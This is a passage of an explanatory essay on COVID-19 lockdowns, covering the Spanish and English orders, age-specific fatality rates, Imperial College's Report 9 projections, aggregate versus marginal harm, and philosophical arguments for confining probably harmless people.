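# COVID-19 lockdowns: restricting mostly harmless people to prevent a catastrophe, and what follows for AI systems

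## What were the COVID-19 lockdowns, and whom did they restrict?

A lockdown is a legal order that keeps a general population at home, or closes most of the places where people meet, regardless of who is infected. In 2020 and 2021, governments across most of the world issued such orders to slow the spread of COVID-19, the respiratory disease caused by the virus SARS-CoV-2. The Chinese government imposed the first on 23 January 2020, in Wuhan and other cities of Hubei province. Italy issued a nationwide order on 9 March. On 24 March, India ordered all 1.3 billion of its people to stay at home, the largest lockdown of the pandemic.

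The news agency AFP kept a count of people affected by lockdowns. According to its figures, carried by Rappler, the count was 500 million on 18 March 2020, passed a billion on 23 March and reached four billion on 7 April. By 18 April it was at least 4.5 billion, or about 58% of the world's population, according to The Star's *Coronavirus* (2020). That total includes people who were only advised to stay at home. An AFP tally of 2 April, in Eastern Eye's *Half of humanity in virus confinement*, separates orders from advice. Of 3.9 billion people, 2.78 billion were legally required to stay at home, which is roughly 70% of the total and more than a third of humanity. Another 600 million, in countries such as Germany and Canada, were urged by their governments to stay at home but did not face fines or arrest for going out. Some 500 million lived under evening and night curfews, and about 30 million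 lived in or around cities that nobody could enter or leave.

### What governments ordered

Spain's version left very little room. The government declared a state of alarm, one of three emergency powers in the Spanish constitution, on 14 March. Its decree, BOE's *Real Decreto 463/2020* (2020) (BOE is the official gazette), let people use public streets for eight kinds of purpose only. They could buy food and medicine, see a doctor, go to work, return home, care for a dependent person or visit a bank or insurer. The other two headings covered emergencies and "analogous" activities, which people had to do alone unless they had good reason not to. Exercise was not on the list. The decree also closed schools, universities, restaurants, museums and most shops. It ran for fifteen days, and parliament extended it six times, to 21 June. Children got their first daily walk on 26 April, after 43 days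 indoors, as the chronology in Spain in English's *Spain's top court rules that State of Alarm lockdown was 'unconstitutional'* records. (The court's objection was to the choice of emergency power.)

Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that UK ministers asked people to limit their contacts on 16 March 2020 and announced a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. In England, the lockdown became law at 1 p.m. on 26 March through *The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) Regulations 2020*. The regulations exempted homeless people and barred everyone else from leaving home "without reasonable excuse". They gave thirteen examples of reasonable excuses, including shopping for necessities, exercising alone or with one's household, giving blood, attending a close relative's funeral, moving house where necessary and escaping a risk of harm. They set no limit on how often people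 could exercise. Because the regulations said a reasonable excuse "includes" these needs, people could also have valid reasons that were not listed. *What constitutes a reasonable excuse to leave the place where you live*, from the National Police Chiefs' Council and College of Policing (published in 2024), therefore told officers to consider each case on its individual facts.

New Zealand and Singapore differed from both in their timing. New Zealand confined its people before it had a large outbreak. Singapore reported its first case in late January, contained the virus for more than two months without a lockdown, and then ordered people to stay at home in early April for nearly two months. These accounts come from *The Ethics of Pandemic Lockdowns*, a briefing paper that the Catholic priest Nicanor Austriaco wrote in June 2020.

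Sweden never issued a general stay-at-home order in that first wave. Its authorities relied on voluntary distancing, restricted gatherings to fewer than 50 people, closed universities and high schools, and advised against visits to care homes. Primary and lower secondary schools stayed open, as the philosopher Julian Savulescu notes in *Ethics of Selective Restriction of Liberty in a Pandemic* (2023). How Sweden fared is disputed. Turkey confined people aged 65 and over for an extended period so that younger people could go out to work.

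"Lockdown" covers several measures that governments can impose separately. Researchers at Oxford built a Stringency Index to compare countries, and Our World in Data lists its nine components, which include school closures, workplace closures, limits on gatherings and public information campaigns. A stay-at-home requirement is one of the nine, so a government can raise its score without confining anyone.

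England and Spain both imposed new restrictions in autumn 2020. England's first regulations lasted until 3 July 2020, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guide *Coronavirus*. Further national restrictions on movement began on 5 November, according to its later guide, *National restrictions on movement, gatherings and businesses*. Spain declared a second national state of alarm on 25 October 2020 and kept it until 9 May 2021, but used it for night curfews and regional rules rather than repeating the spring confinement.

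### How a lockdown differs from quarantine and isolation

For centuries, governments have confined people to stop disease. Isolation confines people known to have an infection, while quarantine confines people known to have been exposed to one. Both are based on a fact about the individual, such as a positive test, a sick housemate, or a recent stay in a region with many cases. The same kind of fact can also end the confinement. In the practice Austriaco describes, the contacts of an infected person stay in quarantine until a test shows whether they have the disease.

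A lockdown applies without any such fact, and no fact of that kind ends it. Neither the Spanish list nor the English one included a negative test. A woman who had spent three weeks alone was under the same rule as her neighbour with a cough. A lockdown is therefore a blanket restriction, one that applies to every member of a class with no assessment of the danger each one poses. In the UK Parliament briefing *The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) Regulations 2020 & the Lockdown Restrictions* (2020), the chair of a parliamentary committee called the lockdown "the most significant and blanket interference with individual liberty in modern times".

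The line between quarantine and lockdown is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Quarantine also confines harmless people, such as someone who has just returned from a badly hit region but may be healthy. But it confines them for a reason that doesn't apply to everyone else, in this case where they have been, while a lockdown requires no such reason. Journalists and officials often called the lockdowns "quarantines", and Austriaco himself writes of "social quarantine". This usage blurs the difference and can make a new kind of order sound like a very old one.

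### Why governments did not pick out the infectious

The obvious alternative was to find the infected and confine only them. In March 2020 most governments could not do it.

Symptoms were a poor guide to who had the virus. They typically appear within six days of exposure but can take as long as fourteen, and some infected people never develop any, according to *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19* (Levin, Hanage and colleagues, 2020). People could also pass on the virus in the days before they felt ill. From antibody surveys in late April, New York State's health department estimated that 1.6 million of New York City's 8 million residents had caught the virus. Levin and colleagues estimate that 1.1 million of those had symptoms, so about half a million had none.

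There were not enough tests to make up for this. New York's official count included about 220,000 cases, so it missed well over a million infected residents. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that limited testing capacity and weak surveillance hid the extent of the spread from decision-makers. British officials were also slow to recognise how much they were missing. GCN Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes* quotes the inquiry's criticism of a "failure to assume there was asymptomatic transmission", so it would be too simple to say that ministers locked the country down because they understood silent transmission.

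Some places did better. Hong Kong had expanded its capacity to test people and trace their contacts after the SARS epidemic of 2002–2004, and according to Austriaco, it never lost control of the virus. Levin and colleagues classify Australia, Iceland, South Korea, Lithuania and New Zealand as countries with comprehensive tracing from early on. But tracing can handle only so many cases, because each new case adds more contacts to find. When people fall ill and cannot say where they caught the disease, which epidemiologists call community spread, there must be carriers whom nobody has identified.

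Epidemiologists measure spread by the reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. If R is 2, a hundred infections lead to two hundred, then four hundred. If R is 0.8, they lead to eighty, then sixty-four. Contact tracing lowers R by isolating infected people, which requires identifying them. A lockdown lowers R by cutting everyone's contacts at once, so governments that had few tests could use it without information about any particular person.

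### How few of them were infected

Most people under lockdown did not have the virus. Levin and colleagues report that a representative survey by the Office for National Statistics in early June 2020, after the first wave, found antibodies in only 5.4% of people in England, plus or minus about one percentage point. Antibody tests miss some past infections, but even after a generous correction, about nine in ten people had never been infected. The share who were infectious on any given day was smaller still, because antibodies remain after an infection ends. Even in New York, among the worst-hit cities in the world, about four in five residents had not been infected by late April.

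These figures describe populations that had spent weeks under restrictions, and the restrictions may partly explain why the figures are so low. Judging a lockdown means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the measure. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so researchers estimate it, usually with a model or by comparison with a similar place that acted differently. The British inquiry's best-known number is one such estimate. Modelling suggested that a mandatory lockdown a week earlier, on 16 March, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. The antibody surveys therefore support the claim that a randomly chosen person was very probably uninfected at the time, but they do not show how many people would have caught the virus if everyone had carried on as normal.

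### How the risk of death rose with age

Many of the people confined were themselves at little risk from the virus. The relevant measure is the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die of it. This rate is much lower than the share of *reported cases* who die, because reported cases leave out most mild infections. New York's 17,000 confirmed deaths by late May were about 8% of its reported cases but only 1% of its estimated infections.

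An average of 1% conceals an enormous range. Levin and colleagues pooled studies from 28 places in advanced economies and found that the rate, in per cent, fits a simple formula:

log₁₀(IFR) = −3.27 + 0.0524 × age

Because the scale is logarithmic, each extra year of age multiplies the risk by the same factor, and the risk doubles about every six years. A review of the epidemiology, *The SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, gives the resulting rates in plain figures:

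| Age | Infection fatality rate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 25 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 55 | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |
| 65 | 1.4% | 1 in 70 |
| 75 | 4.6% | 1 in 22 |
| 85 | 15% | 1 in 7 |

Other estimates give different numbers but show the same pattern by age. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) drew on a wider set of countries and used estimates of all COVID-19 deaths, including those that official counts missed. It puts the fatality rate before vaccines at 0.0023% at age 7, where the risk is lowest, 0.057% at 30, 1.0% at 60 and 20% at 90. Its figure for 30-year-olds is nearly three times what the formula gives, so the second digit of any of these estimates is unreliable. But by its estimates, a 90-year-old was still about 350 times as likely to die of an infection as a 30-year-old. *The real-time infection hospitalisation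 and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic* finds a similar pattern in England. Even in early 2021, when the risk peaked, the fatality rate was 0.0022% among people aged 6 to 24 and 0.71% among those aged 55 to 64.

Besides age, being male, being obese and having certain other illnesses raised the risk, and for the middle-aged the virus was far deadlier than seasonal flu. A healthy student in Madrid would still have found it hard to see the order as being for her own good. But these rates don't measure the danger she posed to others. If she caught the virus, she might pass it to a grandfather who had a one in seven chance of dying from it. As Savulescu describes the official reasoning, everyone was restricted because everyone was assumed capable of transmitting the virus.

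### The tests a restriction has to pass

Lawyers and ethicists judge lockdown orders by proportionality. A restriction must serve a legitimate aim, be suited to that aim, and be necessary, and its harms must not outweigh its benefits. A restriction is necessary only if no milder one would achieve the same aim, a rule known as least restrictive means. If the aim was to keep hospitals from overflowing, and a ban on large gatherings would have done that, an order to stay at home fails the test.

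The Spanish government said in the preamble to its decree that the measures were indispensable and proportionate. The British committee chair was more cautious, writing in her briefing that the lockdown was lawful only while the threat remained grave enough and the measures intruded no further than necessary, so an order that was lawful at first could later become unlawful. She also noted that the health secretary had to review the regulations every 21 days.

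Savulescu sees a difficulty in the rule about milder means, which covers how a government should reach a goal but not what the goal should be. A ban on all contact with friends and family will save more lives than a limit on such contact. If the aim is the fewest possible deaths, no milder measure ever achieves "the same", and the rule permits ever tighter restrictions. How much the rule limits a government therefore depends a good deal on how the government states its aim, and on whether it counts the burden on the people it confines.

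The British inquiry strongly criticised the delay but rejected the criticism that the lockdown of 23 March was wrong. Without it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, "the growth in transmission would have led to an unacceptable loss of life". That claim is true of the whole population but not of any one resident of Leeds or Bristol, who was very probably not infected and whose trip to see a friend would very probably have harmed nobody. Although each person could truthfully say this, the government confined each of them because of what all of them together might do.

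## How can people who are each unlikely to do harm add up to a catastrophe?

A resident of Leeds who visits a friend will cause a death only if she is carrying the virus without knowing it, she passes it on, and the infection proves fatal. In *Chance, consent, and COVID-19*, the philosopher Ryan Doody splits the risk of an evening at the bar into much the same three chances. Each chance is small, and their product is smaller still. But the Leeds resident's friend may infect two colleagues, who then go home to their families. An estimate of the harm from one visit has to include everyone infected as a result, and an estimate for a country has to add up the visits of millions of people. Aggregate risk, the harm expected from a whole group's combined actions, can be enormous even when every member is close to harmless.

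### A worked example

Suppose that 1 person in 500 is infected and that 0.9% of infections are fatal. The first number is illustrative. The second comes from *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), the Imperial College London study better known as Report 9.

The rest depends on R. Plus' *Maths in a minute* (2020) gave a value of 2 to 2.5 for the start of the pandemic, before anyone took precautions, and the World Economic Forum (2020) gave about 3 for the UK. The table compares an R of 2.5 with an R of 0.8, which a country might reach under tight restrictions. Each infected person leads to R infections in the next round, R × R in the round after that, and so on.

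| Step | R = 0.8 | R = 2.5, five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Infections that follow from one infected person | 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4 | 2.5 + 6.25 + 15.6 + 39.1 + 97.7 ≈ 161 |
| Expected deaths among them | 4 × 0.009 = 0.036 | 161 × 0.009 ≈ 1.45 |
| Expected deaths per random person (1 in 500 is infected) | 0.036 ÷ 500 = 0.000072, about 7 in 100,000 | 1.45 ÷ 500 ≈ 0.0029, about 1 in 345 |

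At 0.8 the chain dies out, so its total is finite. At 2.5 it keeps growing until too few people are left to infect, so the table stops after five rounds. Report 9 assumes an average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next, so five rounds take about a month.

In the right-hand column, R is about three times as high and expected deaths are forty times as high. Yet the woman in Leeds is equally likely to be infected in both columns. Most of the difference comes from what other people do after she goes home.

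In a city of a million people, 2,000 would be infected at the start. The chains of infection they start would lead to about 72 deaths at R = 0.8 and about 2,900 at R = 2.5. The second figure is somewhat too high, because nearly a third of the city would have caught the virus by the fifth round, which would already be slowing the spread. The number of carriers is fairly predictable, because people differ in whom they meet and their luck averages out. Copies of one AI model share their flaws, so their failures might not average out in this way.

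R is an average. Report 9 assumes that individual infectiousness follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and shape parameter 0.25, in which most people are barely infectious and a few are extremely infectious. If chance alone accounts for the remaining differences, that assumption implies that about 55% of infected people infect nobody, even when R is 2.5. A random resident's chance of infecting anyone is then 0.45 ÷ 500, or roughly 1 in 1,100. A small number of people cause most of the spread, and in March 2020 nobody could tell in advance who they were.

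### Why "1 in 345" is not one person's share

Treating the last row of the table as a measure of responsibility, with every resident who carried on as normal having a 1 in 345 share in a death, counts the same deaths several times. Suppose Ana infects Ben, Ben infects Carla, and Carla infects Dev, who dies. Dev's death is in Ana's chain of infections, in Ben's and in Carla's, so holding each of them fully responsible would count one death as three.

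One way to make the individual harms add up to the total is to count each death once, against whoever passed on the fatal infection. Everyone who catches the virus catches it from somebody, so over a whole epidemic the average infected person infects just under one other. This is true even if R starts at 2.5, because people infected late mostly meet people who are already immune. By this count, the average infected person causes about 0.009 deaths. Report 9 projects that 81% of the population would catch the virus in an uncontrolled epidemic, which gives 0.81 × 0.009, or about 1 death for every 137 residents. This is higher than 1 in 345 because it covers the whole epidemic rather than one month.

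Average harm still doesn't measure the difference one person makes. That is her marginal harm, the deaths that would not happen if she stayed at home and everyone else behaved as before. The philosophers Christian Barry and Seth Lazar raise this problem as an objection to their own argument in *Justifying Lockdown* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2020), since D might infect B even if A doesn't.

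In an uncontrolled epidemic D very probably will. Suppose the woman in Leeds is infected and would pass the virus to 2.5 people. If 81% of the population is going to catch it sooner or later, then only 19% of those 2.5 people, or 0.475 of a person, would otherwise have escaped. The same discount applies in every later round:

0.475 + 0.226 + 0.107 + … = 0.475 ÷ (1 − 0.475) ≈ 0.9

By the end of the epidemic she has added about one infection to the total. That comes to 0.008 expected deaths if she is infected, and about 1 in 60,000 for a random person, who may not be infected. The estimate is rough because it treats everyone as equally likely to escape infection, but 1 in 60,000 is far below 1 in 345.

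At R = 0.8 the discount almost vanishes. Few people are infected and the epidemic is shrinking, so the four people in her chain would probably never have caught the virus from anyone else. Her marginal harm is then close to the full 7 in 100,000, more than four times what it is in the uncontrolled epidemic. The excuse that it would have happened anyway is therefore strongest when everybody acts on it, and much weaker once other people hold back. It is also weaker if a lockdown or a vaccine is coming, because many of the people she infects this month would otherwise never have been infected.

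Some people may benefit when others are infected. *Externality and Covid 19* points out that elderly people with other illnesses may be hiding at home until enough of the population is immune, so the sooner everyone else catches the virus, the sooner they can come out. A short epidemic with a high peak might be better for them than a long one with a low peak. I think this is right, but only if the epidemic ends through infection rather than vaccination. Hospitals would also have to cope with the high peak, and these people are the most likely to need a bed.

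### What happens when hospitals fill up

Infections are deadlier when hospitals run short of beds, but the calculations so far treat them all as equally deadly. While beds are free, one more patient has little effect on the other patients' care, but once they are full, one more patient means that somebody gets worse care or none. If two people behave in exactly the same way a month apart, and the beds fill up in between, the second can therefore do much more harm.

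Some of the clearest evidence that more COVID-19 patients died than expected when hospitals were busy comes from Israel. *Hospital load and increased COVID-19 related mortality in Israel* (Rossman, Meir and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of all 22,636 COVID-19 patients admitted to Israeli hospitals between mid-July 2020 and mid-January 2021. It used a statistical model to predict how many would die, given each patient's age, sex and condition on arrival. From early September to late October, when more than 500 patients nationwide were severely ill, 620 died within fourteen days, compared with a predicted 483. In a second busy period that winter, 524 died, compared with a predicted 381. The excess made up 22% of deaths in the first busy period and 27% in the second. In the quieter weeks between them, 209 died, compared with a predicted 186, a difference that could be due to chance.

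The Israeli health ministry had put the limit of adequate care at 800 severely ill patients, so deaths rose well before hospitals reached the official threshold. The risk of death probably rises gradually, and faster as staff and equipment run short, rather than jumping at a single threshold. The study had no data on patients' other illnesses, so it can't rule out every other explanation. But the excess deaths appeared, faded and returned along with the patient load, which is hard to explain by a change in the patients alone.

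Studies elsewhere mostly find the same effect, though its size varies a lot. *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates* finds that in 88 US hospitals for military veterans, COVID-19 patients in intensive care at times of peak demand had nearly twice the risk of death of those treated when demand was low. The effect was smaller in Austria, where *Intensive care unit caseload and workload and their association with outcomes* finds that running a unit above 100% of capacity raised the risk of death by 18% in 2020–2022, but did not raise it significantly over 2013–2022 as a whole. In an ordinary year, an overfull unit may be able to borrow staff from nearby units, which is harder when those units are full too.

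Overload was a real possibility. Even with stay-at-home orders in force, almost a third of hospitals in England filled all their ventilator beds in the first wave, including extra beds created for the emergency, according to *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk*.

Full hospitals also endanger people whom the virus would barely affect, such as a healthy student injured in a car crash. *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) describes American hospitals suspending preventive and planned treatment, so that some patients' serious conditions went undiagnosed and got worse. *When is Lockdown Justified?* (White, van Basshuysen and Frisch, 2021) counts the loss of access to medical care as a risk in addition to infection.

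A threshold can matter even before an epidemic is close to it. *Rational social distancing policy during epidemics with limited healthcare capacity* (2022) models infections that become more harmful when hospitals fill up. Provided the greater harm is not too extreme, the paper finds it rational to distance *more* strongly than if every infection were that harmful from the beginning. With a threshold, distancing reduces the number of infections and also keeps the remaining ones less harmful.

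### Report 9

Imperial College's COVID-19 Response Team published Report 9 on 16 March 2020, a week before the British lockdown. The report used an individual-based model, which simulates each person separately, that the team had originally built for pandemic flu. Each simulated person belongs to a household and may attend a school or workplace, with details drawn from census data, class sizes and commuting distances. In the model, the virus spreads when people meet, with about a third of transmission in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community.

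Its main inputs for COVID-19 were a starting R of 2.4, with alternatives from 2.0 to 2.6, and the fatality rate of 0.9%, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%. It assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital treatment and that 30% of those would need critical care. Only about 1 infected person in 76 would therefore need critical care, but that adds up to a very large number of patients when most of a country falls ill within a few months. According to van Basshuysen and White (2021), in *Were Lockdowns Justified?*, the starting R and the fatality rate are both well within the range of later estimates.

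Ferguson and colleagues projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no control measures and people did not change their behaviour. They also projected that demand for critical care would peak at more than 30 times the supply in both countries. The death totals do not include any deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals.

These are the report's most famous numbers, and many people took them for a forecast. The report itself calls the scenario "unlikely", because people would start avoiding each other without an order. White and colleagues call it a projection: a statement of what would follow from certain assumptions, whether or not those assumptions ever come true. It marks the far end of the range. (Whether so uncertain a model was good enough to act on is a separate dispute.)

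The report mainly compared policies. *Mitigation* would slow the epidemic while leaving R above 1, so that immunity built up as people caught the virus. *Suppression* would push R below 1. These are the projections for Great Britain with a starting R of 2.4. The ranges for suppression depend on how many intensive care cases the government waits for before acting.

| Policy | Deaths | Peak critical care beds (capacity about 5,000) |
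|---|---|---|
| No measures | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation: isolate the sick, quarantine their households, distance the over-70s | about 250,000 | at least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: isolate the sick, quarantine their households, distance everyone | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
| Suppression: isolate the sick, distance everyone, close schools and universities | 12,000–53,000 | 1,200–5,700 |
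| Suppression: all of these measures, with distancing for everyone | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

The second row matters most for the people who were probably harmless. It restricts people who are ill, those who live with them and those in most danger, and leaves everyone else fairly free. In the model, this halves deaths but still leaves hospitals overwhelmed. Part of the reason is that only about two-thirds of cases in the model have symptoms clear enough for them to isolate, and only 70% of those comply. Every policy that gets R close to 1 or below includes distancing for the whole population.

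"Distancing" in the model is less strict than a lockdown, however. People cut their contacts in the community by 75% and their contacts at work by 25%, which the report distinguishes from "a complete lockdown which additionally prevents people going to work". The report therefore supports restrictions on everyone more directly than it supports the order Britain issued a week later. It also sets aside the ethical and economic costs. According to the report, suppression would have to continue, at least on and off, until a vaccine arrived, perhaps for 18 months or more. If governments relaxed the measures too soon, the epidemic could return at something like its original size.

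Van Basshuysen and White pick out the scenario closest to what Britain did, for which the model projected that critical care demand would peak at 4,000 beds. About 3,900 were occupied in England alone at the April peak. The match is close, but they had to choose the scenario after the fact, and another would have given a different number.

### Why one person staying at home changes so little

R depends on both the biology of the virus and how often people meet. Suppose that R is 2.4 when everyone goes out as usual, and that people who are out meet at random. If one person halves her outings, R for the country stays at 2.4. If everybody halves their outings, any two people are only a quarter as likely to be out at the same time, and R falls to 0.6. If half the population stays at home while the other half carries on as usual, those who go out meet half as many people as before, so R among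 them is 1.2 and the epidemic still grows. The real effects would be smaller, since people would still infect others in their household.

*Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement* (2021) makes the same point in terms of incentives. The expected loss from infection rises in proportion to activity for an individual, but with the square of activity for a planner who counts everyone's losses, because each risky contact involves two people. The gap between what individuals choose and what the planner would want is proportional to the number of undetected infections, so it would close if tests could find every carrier.

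Without such tests, people in this model who each sensibly weigh their own risks go out too much. *Infection arbitrage* (2020) reaches the broader but weaker conclusion that, under nearly any assumptions about how risks and losses change over time, people's own choices are not the best ones for everyone. This is because each person's choice affects others, both by spreading the virus and by adding to the peak load on hospitals. In the model in *Covid-19 Infection Externalities* (Bethune and Korinek, 2020), the best policy concentrates on the infected. If a government can't target them, one extra infection costs society an estimated $586,000 or so, and very little of that falls on a healthy young person who goes out.

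Staying in has the opposite problem, because the person who does it bears the whole burden. If the woman in Leeds had given up her visit while her neighbours went out as usual, she would have protected herself and perhaps her friend, but R in Leeds would not have changed.

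## Can it be right to confine someone who is probably harmless?

Philosophers have several arguments for confining people like the woman in Leeds. Some support confining everybody, some support confining only the old, and one may justify little more than masks.

### How likely does harm have to be?

John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that the state may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to other people. This principle easily covers someone known to be infectious. Savulescu compares such a person to a child who brings a bottle of bleach to school. A teacher may take the bottle away, whatever the child wants, because it endangers the other children.

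But the teacher can see the bottle. If 1 person in 500 is infected, a lockdown is more like sending 500 children home because one of them has bleach in her bag and nobody knows who. Mill's principle can justify that only if it covers the risk of harm as well as harm itself.

There is a strong case for counting some risks as harm. Police may restrain a man who is swinging a knife at passers-by without waiting to see whether he hits anyone. But sober drivers also put other people's lives at risk, as does anyone who cooks dinner for friends, so if every risk counted as harm, the state could forbid almost anything.

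Whether a 1 in 500 risk justifies a restriction depends on how serious the possible harm is and how burdensome the restriction would be. A 1 in 500 chance that a suitcase contains a bomb is reason enough to clear a railway station, but the same chance that it contains a stolen laptop isn't. Airports screen every passenger, though far fewer than 1 in 500 carry a bomb, and few passengers feel wronged, because the screening takes minutes. The same suspicion would not justify holding them all for six weeks, which is how long Spain kept its children indoors. As Savulescu points out, Mill's principle allows restrictions that prevent harm to others but does not settle how much restriction a given risk can justify.

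The state may have reason to restrict the woman in Leeds even if she is one of the 499 in 500 who aren't carrying the virus, because what she may do depends on what she can know at the time. If she is uninfected, her visit can't infect anyone, and "1 in 500" describes only what she and the government don't know. But suppose somebody picks up one of 500 revolvers, knowing that one is loaded, and fires it at a stranger. She has done something terrible even if the gun turns out to be empty.

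The revolver example proves less than it seems to, because firing at strangers benefits no one, while seeing a friend is worth a good deal. If the risk comes partly from not knowing who is infected, finding out removes most of it. A government that could cheaply test people but confines them instead therefore has a much weaker case than one that has no tests.

### Self-defence and easy rescue

Some philosophers have justified lockdown as self-defence. They argue that each person might be a carrier and so endangers everyone she meets, and that those people are allowed to protect themselves by restricting her movements if nothing milder works. Because this is true of everyone, the default is a strict lockdown of the whole population, and anyone who wants an exemption has to argue for it.

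The obvious objection is that confinement is out of proportion to the threat. Nobody may lock a neighbour indoors for weeks over so small a risk. Defenders of the argument admit that this is puzzling but reply that the same puzzle arises elsewhere. One person's flight hardly affects the climate, yet many people believe in a duty to fly less. This reply is fair, but accepting it means more or less giving up self-defence as the justification. If the danger comes from what millions of people do together, the argument has to be about what each of them owes to a joint effort.

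Savulescu borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which many wounded men lie in a desert, desperately thirsty. An equally large number of people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will carry it to the men. One pint shared among all the men gives each perhaps an extra drop, but all the pints together relieve their thirst. From cases like this, Savulescu derives a duty of collective easy rescue. If the members of a group could all do something that would together provide a large benefit, they ought to do it, provided that the burden on each of them is small.

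This explains why "my visit makes no difference" is a poor excuse. But if 900 pints would be enough, it isn't clear why the thousandth person must give hers. Savulescu accepts this difficulty and answers that the duty should fall on the smallest group that can provide the benefit, or on whichever group it would be fairest to ask. For example, people who have five pints should give before people who have two.

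The condition that the sacrifice be small matters even more. Wearing a mask is about as small a sacrifice as a pint of water, but weeks of confinement are a much greater one, at least for a student who has little to fear from the virus. Savulescu therefore doubts that lockdown was an easy rescue for the young. He accepts that a graver emergency could justify greater sacrifices, and that a virus as lethal as Ebola would have done so. He denies that COVID-19 was that grave, and cites Sweden's low excess mortality (deaths above the normal number) as evidence. This is the weakest step in his case, because many Swedes kept their distance without an order, so their death toll doesn't measure how dangerous the virus would have been if people had carried on as usual.

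### Adding up the harms, or answering to each person

Under cost-benefit analysis, a lockdown is justified if people would gain more from it in total than they would lose. This avoids the question of who owes what to whom. Its appeal is that everyone's interests count equally, including those of the retired teacher who would have died without the lockdown and the waiter who lost his job because of it.

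The problem with comparing total harms and benefits is how much this can require of one person. Suppose a young woman could take on a 10% chance of dying, and that this would cut the risk of death for each of eleven strangers by one percentage point. If they all have equally long to live, the comparison favours her taking the risk, because it would prevent 0.11 expected deaths and add 0.10. Savulescu uses a similar example to show what utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare, can require. He also mentions the survival lottery, a thought experiment in which the state kills a randomly chosen healthy person and uses the organs to save up to eight others. Most people think there is a limit to what a government may do to one person to increase total welfare.

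Cost-benefit analysis does not distinguish between being at risk and putting others at risk, so it can also support coercing people who are no danger to others. Suppose the benefits of screening all women aged 50 to 70 for breast cancer every two years outweighed the costs, including the cost of forcing women to attend. A law that forced them would still seem wrong, and worse than a law that confined infectious people, because a woman who skips her screening endangers nobody else.

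Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, considers each person separately instead of adding up gains and losses across people. It holds that an action is right only if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it. In practice, this means comparing the strongest complaint that any one person has against each option. In Scanlon's best-known example, an engineer's arm is trapped in the equipment broadcasting the World Cup final, and freeing it would interrupt the match for fifteen minutes. A billion viewers would be annoyed, but none has a complaint nearly as strong as the engineer's, so the broadcast should stop.

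Contractualists who have written about lockdown imagine a similar case. A government finds that the benefits of a lockdown slightly outweigh the costs. Then a representative of a coffee chain presents survey data showing that millions of people are irritated at missing their morning coffee. Counting this irritation would make the costs greater than the benefits. Contractualists think it should not count against somebody's life at all, however many people feel it, although a child's missed schooling should. A defender of cost-benefit analysis could reply that no real analysis includes annoyance about coffee. But then somebody has decided what to leave out and has to be able to defend that decision.

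Contractualism doesn't forbid lockdowns, even though it compares individuals and each visit does very little harm. An old person's complaint is against the policy of letting everyone carry on as usual, not against any one visitor. In Imperial College's projection of an uncontrolled epidemic, 81% of people catch the virus, and an infected 85-year-old has about a 15% chance of dying. An 85-year-old who is as likely as anyone else to be infected therefore faces about a 12% chance of death. That is a very strong complaint to weigh against a couple of months at home, even without adding up harms across different people.

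The same method can support exceptions. Schoolchildren might propose that everyone stay at home except them. The schools should open if the extra infections would give nobody a complaint as strong as a child's complaint about losing months of school. Students could make a similar case only in a city with few infections. Where the virus is rare enough, people of every age might have a stronger complaint against the restrictions than anyone has against lifting them.

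These comparisons are of each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. A 1 in 10 risk of death for each of ten people and a one-in-a-million risk for each of a million people both lead to one expected death. A simple cost-benefit analysis treats them alike, whereas the contractualist thinks the ten have a far stronger complaint. The same applies to people whom a lockdown harms. If it delays diagnosis for a few patients who are very likely to have cancer, their complaints may rival that of the 85-year-old. If it slightly raises the risk for millions, no one has a strong complaint, even though just as many people may die. The contractualist can consistently reply that the tiny risks of infection add up to a large risk for somebody, and the tiny risks of late diagnosis don't. But the result is still hard to accept, especially in defence of a policy meant to stop tiny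 risks from adding up.

Numbers seem to matter in other cases too. If a rescuer can save either one person or five, the five have a strong claim to be saved, although none of them has a stronger complaint than the one. It might also be right to save ten people from paralysis in all four limbs rather than one from death. Many contractualists therefore allow limited aggregation, in which serious complaints can be added up and weighed against each other but trivial ones never count against grave ones.

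Suppose that lifting a lockdown would give a million older people a complaint of strength 0.4, and that keeping it would give half a million possible cancer patients a complaint of strength 0.7. The totals are 400,000 and 350,000, so the lockdown stays. But these strengths are invented, and if the patients' complaint were 0.9, their total would be 450,000 and the lockdown would be lifted. Contractualists who add up complaints this way need much the same kind of weights that they criticise economists for using. They still differ from economists in excluding trivial losses, such as a missed coffee, before adding, and in looking first at whoever stands to lose the most.

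### Why do people accept quarantine but not detention for predicted crimes?

If a 1 in 500 chance of infecting others can justify confinement, then perhaps a 1 in 500 chance of committing a violent crime can too. Hardly anyone accepts this, and preventive detention, which holds people to stop future crimes rather than to punish past ones, is controversial even for people who are far more dangerous.

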